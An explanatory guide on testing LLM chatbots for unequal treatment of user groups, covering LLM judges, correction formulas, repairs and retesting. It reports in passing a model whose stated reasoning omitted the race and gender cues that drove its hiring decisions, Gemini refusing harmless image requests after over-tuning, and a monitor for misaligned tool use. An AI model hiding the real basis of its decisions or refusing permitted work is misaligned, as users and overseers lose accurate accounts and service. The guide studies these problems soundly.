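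Two judges can even reach opposite conclusions about the same replies. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had small models answer questions from invented patients who wrote in various styles, and had other small models judge the answers. According to one judge, patients whose messages lacked detail were advised to seek medical care significantly more often than patients who wrote carefully, while according to another they were advised to do so significantly less often. A tester could exploit such disagreement. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examined 2,361 hypotheses and found that 94.4% of the false ones could be made to look true by some choice of labelling model and prompt. That figure shows what a determined cheat could do. An ordinary choice of model more often hid a real effect than produced a false one. Still, the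 risk of cheating is a good reason to choose the judge before seeing any results.

A panel of judges helps less when the judges make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that this matters more than the number of judges, and that mixing models from different companies doesn't by itself make their errors independent. For example, if every judge mistakes simple English for condescension, the majority vote will be wrong too.

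### Checking the judge separately for each group

The caseworker therefore has to compare the judge with human raters separately for each group. The steps below adapt Crayton's protocol to human raters.

1. She writes down the outcome, the groups and how much error in the gap she will tolerate. With a limit of one percentage point on the real gap, a judge that could be wrong by two is useless.
2. She draws a random sample of replies from each group, using the same questions for both where possible. Difficult cases help to find the judge's weaknesses, but they misrepresent its accuracy. After one of Crayton's follow-up messages, 67% of the scorer's flags were right in a sample of hard cases and 96% in a balanced one.
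3. At least two people rate each reply without knowing the judge's verdict, the hypothesis or, as far as possible, the tenant's group. She reports how often they agree and settles disagreements by a rule fixed in advance.
4. For each group, she counts the replies that both the people and the judge flag, that only the people flag, that only the judge flags, and that neither flags. From these she calculates sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals.
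5. She calculates the gap between groups twice on the same replies, once from the judge's verdicts and once from the people's, and puts a confidence interval around the difference between the two results.
6. If that interval lies within her limit, she keeps the judge. Otherwise she corrects its results or stops using it.
7. She repeats the check whenever the judge, its instructions or the chatbot changes.

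The check itself needs a large sample. With 200 acceptable replies per group, the judge in the example would wrongly flag about four in one group and eight in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reliably distinguishing 98% specificity from 96% takes about 1,140 acceptable replies per group.

For the correction, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978:

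$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{\text{judge's rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

For native speakers this gives (0.0434 − 0.02) ÷ 0.78, and for non-native speakers (0.0628 − 0.04) ÷ 0.76. Both equal 3%, so the false gap disappears. If the caseworker saved money by checking the judge only on native speakers and used those error rates for everyone, she would get 3% and 5.5%, a larger false gap than before the correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same problem in a comparison of two models on biology questions. Applying one model's error rates to both made the better model look worse, and the confidence interval excluded the true difference.

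Even separate corrections can be too imprecise for rare outcomes. Suppose people rate 1,100 random replies from each group, and the judge rates 10,000. The corrected gap then has a margin of error of about 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the human ratings alone. The caseworker would do better to use the judge only to choose which replies people read. If people check everything the judge flags (1,062 replies here) and a random 1,000 of the unflagged replies from each group, the margin falls to about 0.8 points. Each unflagged reply in that sample has to count for the nine or ten it represents.

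## Turning a finding into a repair and testing it

Suppose the caseworker's results hold up, and replies average 3.90 for helpfulness to non-native speakers and 4.20 to native speakers (all figures about the tenants' chatbot are still invented). A repair works only if it acts on the cause, and most of this gap comes from the tenants' requests rather than the first-language field in their profiles. The city's first idea, deleting that field, would cost almost nothing but would leave most of the gap in place.

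### Finding the cause

The caseworker can narrow the cause down by changing one thing at a time and sending the non-native speakers' requests again.

| Change (each row adds to the one above) | Average for non-native speakers | Gap to native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.90 | 0.30 |
| Delete the first-language field | 4.00 | 0.20 |
| Correct spelling and grammar without adding facts | 4.04 | 0.16 |
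| Add the facts that tenants left out | 4.18 | 0.02 |

Deleting the field leaves a gap of 0.20, which the city had already decided was too large. Most of that remaining gap closes only when somebody adds the missing facts, so the city needs a chatbot that asks for them. Making the changes in a different order could somewhat alter how much of the gap each one closes, but would probably still show that deleting the field isn't enough.

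The city's instructions to the model may also be the cause. A well-meant line such as "refer tenants with limited English to an adviser" could explain why those tenants get vaguer replies. The caseworker can remove the line and run the test again.

If a product stores information about its users, the tester should also find out which part of it affects the answers. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) sent 13 models the same questions with no personal information, with a user profile, with notes from earlier conversations, and with both. Personal information made the models more likely to bring up irrelevant details, leave out useful options and agree too readily with the user.

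Their measure of omitted options would suit the caseworker. For each useful option, it is the share of replies to one group that leave the option out, minus the share for everyone else. If the chatbot fails to mention that tenants can appeal without a lawyer in 30% of replies to non-native speakers and 10% of replies to others, the score is 20 points. Wang and colleagues interpret a high score as evidence that the group attribute causes the omission. That goes too far, because they compared 50 invented users who could differ in age, income and health at once. Changing one attribute at a time would give more convincing evidence.

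Asking the model to explain itself is a poor way to find the cause. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had language models decide which job applicants to interview. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet's interview rate was 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black applicants than for white applicants, and for women than for men. On 63 résumés, its decision changed when only the signal of race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either.

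### When the cause lies in training

A developer can also run the test on copies of the model saved at different stages of training. If the gap is already in the copy that has only learned to predict text, the training text is a likely source. If the gap appears later, the developer should examine the example answers or the ratings used in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's stereotype rates fell after reinforcement learning, so the last stage isn't always the source. Outsiders can make this comparison only for open models whose developers also publish the earlier versions.

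Ratings can still introduce bias. People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and its scores guide the chatbot's training. If the reward model scores replies in one dialect inaccurately, the chatbot may learn the wrong way to answer people who speak it.

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 requests, each with a better and a worse reply. They used rules to convert the requests and replies into African American English, then checked how often each model still scored the better reply higher. All 17 became less accurate, by 1 to 7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One request was for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. The reward model scored a refusal higher in standard English, but scored the reply that gave the PIN higher in the dialect version, which differed by little more than a missing "is".

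The reward models also preferred replies in standard English, even when the request was in the dialect. This evidence is weaker because conversion rules produced the dialect replies, and speakers rated the output of one set of rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On human-written dialect texts paired with human translations, six reward models scored standard English significantly higher, nine scored the dialect higher, and two showed no significant preference. The low scores for the dialect replies may therefore partly reflect clumsy conversion. Mire and colleagues tested only the reward models, so their results don't show how much worse a finished chatbot would serve speakers of the dialect.

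They suggest that a shortage of dialect texts in the reward models' training data is part of the cause. A developer could test this by adding such texts, retraining the reward model and measuring the drop again.

### Withholding information or telling the model to ignore it

The simplest repair is to keep identity information away from the model. This can work when the model reacts to a field, a name or a stored memory, but other details may reveal the same information. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised résumés. Models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over applicants from Georgetown and Emory. Those colleges differ in more than race, but a repair aimed specifically at race reduced the gap, which suggests that the models had inferred the applicants' race.

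Removing a name can't fix a gap caused by how people write, because the writing stays the same. If a tenant writes that the landlord "say I go end of month", the chatbot will misinterpret her message just as badly whether the name on her account is Katarzyna or Kate. It may also infer from her grammar that she isn't a native speaker. Withholding the profile can make service worse, because without a tenant's first language the chatbot can't identify who needs an interpreter.

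Telling the model not to discriminate is just as easy and often works in simple tests, but it can fail when the prompt includes details about the employer. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles. With short, generic hiring prompts, the models showed little bias. They then added an employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. Despite the same instructions, the models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points.

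Having the three commercial models reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers couldn't explain the direction of the bias. They suspected the phrases praising diversity on Meta's careers page, but the bias persisted when they deleted them. Newer models may react differently, but the result shows that an employer can't rely on an instruction just because it worked in someone else's prompt.

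Telling a model not to be biased also tends to lower its difference awareness, as the earlier multiple-choice tests showed. An employer or city that adds such an instruction should therefore check whether the model still distinguishes between people when it should.

### Separating the content of an answer from its style

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, propose a repair that removes identity information only where it is irrelevant. It has three steps:

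1. Software finds statements of identity in the request, such as "I am a high school student", and a language model judges whether the right answer depends on them.
2. A model deletes the irrelevant ones and answers the neutral request.
3. If the developer wants personal answers, a model adapts the style of the neutral answer to the user. A check then compares the meaning of the two versions, and if it has changed, the user gets the neutral one.

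The researchers tested the first two steps on three open models, with 18 identities and four sets of questions. They measured how far the score for each identity was from the average:

$$\text{personalisation bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|s_i - \bar{s}\right|$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the score for identity *i*, and *s̄* is the average over all *n* identities. The method lowered this figure by 51% to 94% in all twelve combinations of model and question set. Telling the model to ignore identity was less reliable. It lowered the figure by 73% on general knowledge questions and by only about 10% on two other sets, and it raised the figure by 32% on a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests.

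These reductions are less impressive than they look, because once the method has deleted "I am a Muslim" and "I am a PhD", the requests are nearly identical and the answers can hardly differ. The bias was also small to begin with, under one percentage point in ten of the twelve combinations. The more informative result is that the deletions didn't reduce accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B answered 80.5% of one set of questions correctly with the method and 80.3% when no identity was stated. The researchers checked 500 rewritten questions by hand and found that 98.8% were rewritten correctly. One mistake replaced "woman" with "person" in a question about what it means when a woman has short hair.

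The third step is useful if a city wants to simplify the wording for some tenants without simplifying the advice. In a test with high-school and PhD users, simply instructing the model to adapt its style increased the bias on two of three question sets. Zhang and colleagues' method kept the bias low while changing the reading level considerably, but it requires several extra model calls for each reply.

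The method covers only identities that users state outright. A developer could extend it by having a model restate every request in plain, correct English before answering. That might recover the 0.04 points that the tenants lose through spelling and grammar. It couldn't supply a fact that a tenant never mentioned, and if the model guessed the fact, the tenant might fill in the wrong form.

### Changing the ratings or the model's internal activity

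A developer who traces a gap to the ratings can collect more ratings from the group concerned or use a different reward model. The model with the smallest gap may not serve the group best. In the tests by Mire and colleagues, one reward model's score fell 1 point on dialect texts, from 74% to 73%, and another's fell 4 points, from 89% to 85%. Speakers of the dialect would be better off with the second model, because it still scored higher on dialect texts.

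Mire and colleagues warn that more data won't remove prejudices that a model learned earlier in training. It is also unclear which responses should be rated highly. They cite research in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. A developer therefore has to ask speakers what they want before paying for thousands of ratings. Retraining is also expensive, and the city can't retrain a model it rents.

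Karvonen and Marks tried a cheaper alternative, which changes the model's internal activity while it runs. At each point in a text, a language model represents what it has read as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about white people and for texts about Black people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that corresponds to race. They then adjusted every activation *v*:

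$$v' = v - \left(\langle v, u\rangle - b\right)u$$

Here *u* is the race direction, scaled to length 1. ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ measures how far the activation *v* lies along it, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. Suppose résumés with white names average 3 on this measure and résumés with Black names average 1 (invented figures). The midpoint is 2, and after the adjustment every résumé scores 2. The model can then no longer use that direction to distinguish applicants by race. The researchers did the same for gender.

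In four open models, this reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1. It also worked on the college names, even though the researchers had found the directions using artificial scenarios with no real résumés.

The method lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Erasing the directions without moving activations to the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The researchers didn't measure difference awareness. A model that can't easily use a person's religion when it screens applicants might also treat a hijab and a baseball cap as legally equivalent. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which customers of commercial chatbots don't have.

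### How Google's repair went too far

In February 2024, Google added a tool for generating pictures of people to its Gemini chatbot. Earlier image generators had often drawn people of one type, so Google tuned this one to show a range of people. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures that gave historical figures the wrong race. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported that Google had paused the feature after critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke".

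Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that the tuning didn't account for requests that clearly shouldn't produce a range of people. Someone who asks for a picture of a person walking a dog may welcome variety, but someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get a white veterinarian. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, he wrote, and refused some harmless requests.

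A test of difference awareness could have caught this before the launch. The tester writes 100 requests that specify a group or historical setting and 100 that leave the choice open. For the specific requests, she counts how many pictures show the right people and treats a refusal as a failure. She generates several pictures for each open request and counts how many requests produce pictures that all show the same group.

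| Version (invented figures) | Specific requests with the right people | Open requests with only one group | Difference awareness | Contextual awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.90 | 90 ÷ 170 = 0.53 |
| After tuning | 30 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 0.30 | 30 ÷ 35 = 0.86 |

A developer who tested only the open requests would see a large improvement, because the share that produce only one group falls from 80% to 5%. But difference awareness also falls, from 0.90 to 0.30, because the tuning made the model more likely to vary race where it shouldn't. The test catches this only if somebody thinks to include a request for soldiers from 1943, though a team that has just tuned a model to vary people's race has good reason to look for such requests.

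### How to retest

The city decides to delete the first-language field and have the chatbot ask for missing facts. Before anyone starts work on the repair, the caseworker writes down how she will judge it.

1. **She fixes the threshold.** The repair succeeds if the 90% confidence interval for the helpfulness gap lies entirely within 0.20 points of zero. She also sets limits for every other outcome she will check.
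2. **She keeps some requests and cues back.** The supplier may see half of the housing problems and half of the participants' messages, but not the rest. Otherwise it could tune the chatbot to the test. Karvonen and Marks followed this principle when they tested their repair on real résumés and college names that had played no part in building it. The new requests should also resemble ordinary use, because the hiring bias appeared only with realistic details.
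3. **She tests the old version again.** If she picked the topics with the largest gaps for repair, some of those gaps were large partly by chance and would shrink next time even if nobody changed anything. Running both versions on the new requests, with the same raters, separates the effect of the repair from this effect. The measurements also have to be repeatable. Harvey and colleagues found that most of the practitioners they interviewed didn't consider this when choosing a tool.
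4. **She includes every group.** A repair for Polish speakers can make replies worse for Vietnamese speakers, for native speakers who left school early, or for people who use screen readers. The hiring models disadvantaged white men, so a tester who looked only for bias against women and Black applicants would have found none.
5. **She measures general quality.** This includes accuracy, refusals and how many people give up, as well as cases where groups need different answers.

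The retest gives these results:

| Outcome | Old version | New version | Limit fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for native speakers | 4.20 | 4.22 | At least 4.15 |
| Average for non-native speakers | 3.92 | 4.12 | At least 4.00 |
| Gap (90% interval) | 0.28 (0.22 to 0.34) | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.16) | Interval within ±0.20 |
| Tenants who leave before getting an answer | 8% | 11% | At most 12% |
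| Tenants needing an interpreter who hear about the free service | 60% | 15% | At least 60% |

The helpfulness gap has fallen well below the threshold, and the extra questions have driven away only a few more tenants. But the chatbot now mentions interpreters to far fewer of the people who need them, because it used to rely on the field that the city deleted. Few requests concern hearings, so this barely affects the average. To fix this, the chatbot can mention interpreters to everyone who asks about a hearing, and the caseworker tests that version before the city releases it.

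Monitoring has to continue after the release, since the supplier may replace the underlying model at any time. The caseworker runs a smaller paired test every month and after every known change. If she used the 5% significance level each time, the twelve monthly tests would produce at least one false alarm in 46% of years (1 − 0.95¹²), even if the chatbot had no gap. She therefore repeats the test with new requests before she reports a problem. She also reads complaints and a sample of real conversations, which may reveal failures that her requests don't cover.

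Automatic monitoring can't replace these paired tests, because a single conversation doesn't reveal a difference between groups. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one such monitoring system, which is meant to catch misaligned behaviour when the model uses tools.

### What developers now report

Developers publish system cards, documents that describe the tests they ran on a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has three tests under "bias and integrity", which cover political even-handedness, stereotypes and elections. An Anthropic card from June lists the same three.

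Anthropic tests for stereotyping with BBQ, the question set whose scores can vary with the format of the prompt. When the text didn't reveal the answer, Mythos 5.1 correctly answered "unknown" every time. When the text did reveal it, the model was right 89.9% of the time, up from 84.1% for Mythos 5. Its bias score on these questions was −0.91%, which indicates a slight overcorrection. The model was slightly more likely to answer incorrectly when the right answer confirmed a stereotype, for example when the forgetful person in a story was the 78-year-old.

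BBQ's questions are about people in a story, so it can't show whether an old user gets worse help than a young one. The political test comes closer to measuring first-person fairness. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing points of view, and another Claude model judges whether both get equally serious treatment. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. Anthropic also tests the model in several languages and acknowledges that quality varies between them, but reports these results under capabilities rather than bias.

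The only test under bias evaluations in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, also from 2026, is one of first-person fairness. Unlike BBQ, it directly tests how the model treats its user, but when OpenAI published its name-based method in 2024, it acknowledged that information other than names probably affects fairness too.

OpenAI begins the GPT-6 Astra card with the seven points it considers most important to know about the launch, and fairness is not among them. One of the seven does concern a group of users, but it describes a deliberate difference in treatment, in which the model applies stricter limits for people under 18.

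Anthropic reports no change to its release in response to the BBQ scores, which is reasonable if the scores were good. But when reviewers in its self-harm tests noticed that the model sometimes described self-harm as a way to cope, Anthropic rewrote its chatbot's instructions before the launch. Google changed its product over a fairness failure in 2024, but only after the public had found it. Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned, but didn't say what the tests would measure or what score would be good enough.

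### Who should run the tests

Developers are best placed to find a cause. They have the real conversations, earlier versions of the model and the reward models, and they can test before anyone gets hurt. Mire and colleagues could examine 17 reward models only because the developers had published them. Developers can also act on what they find, whereas an outside tester may have to wait months for a reply.

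The weakness of company testing is that the company chooses what to measure and what counts as good enough, and it loses money if a result delays a launch. Anthropic states that it ran most of the tests in its September card. It also uses outside evaluators, but says their work informs its decisions about systemic risks. A company can test honestly and still choose questions about strangers in a story, even though its users need to know whether they get worse answers. Independent testers can ask questions a company overlooked and apply the same test to its competitors. However, they usually have less data, and a company can dismiss their prompts as unrealistic.

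*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) proposes dividing the work differently. It recommends that companies providing AI systems study how their development decisions affect fairness and disclose whom they serve. Failing that, they should at least release enough information for outside researchers to do the studies. The organisations that deploy these systems, such as the city, should disclose how they personalise replies and run their own evaluations, because they are closer to the users. The hiring experiments support giving these organisations this role, because the bias appeared when Karvonen and Marks added details of a particular employer, and a developer can't test every employer's prompt in advance.

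This proposal favours disclosure and evaluation over rules that enforce fair outcomes. That makes sense while nobody can reliably predict how a change in training will affect a tenant, but disclosure alone doesn't oblige anyone to repair anything. For the tenants' chatbot, the supplier should look for causes in the model and build the repair. The charity should hold the unseen requests and run the retest, and the city's contract with the supplier should set out what happens if the chatbot fails.
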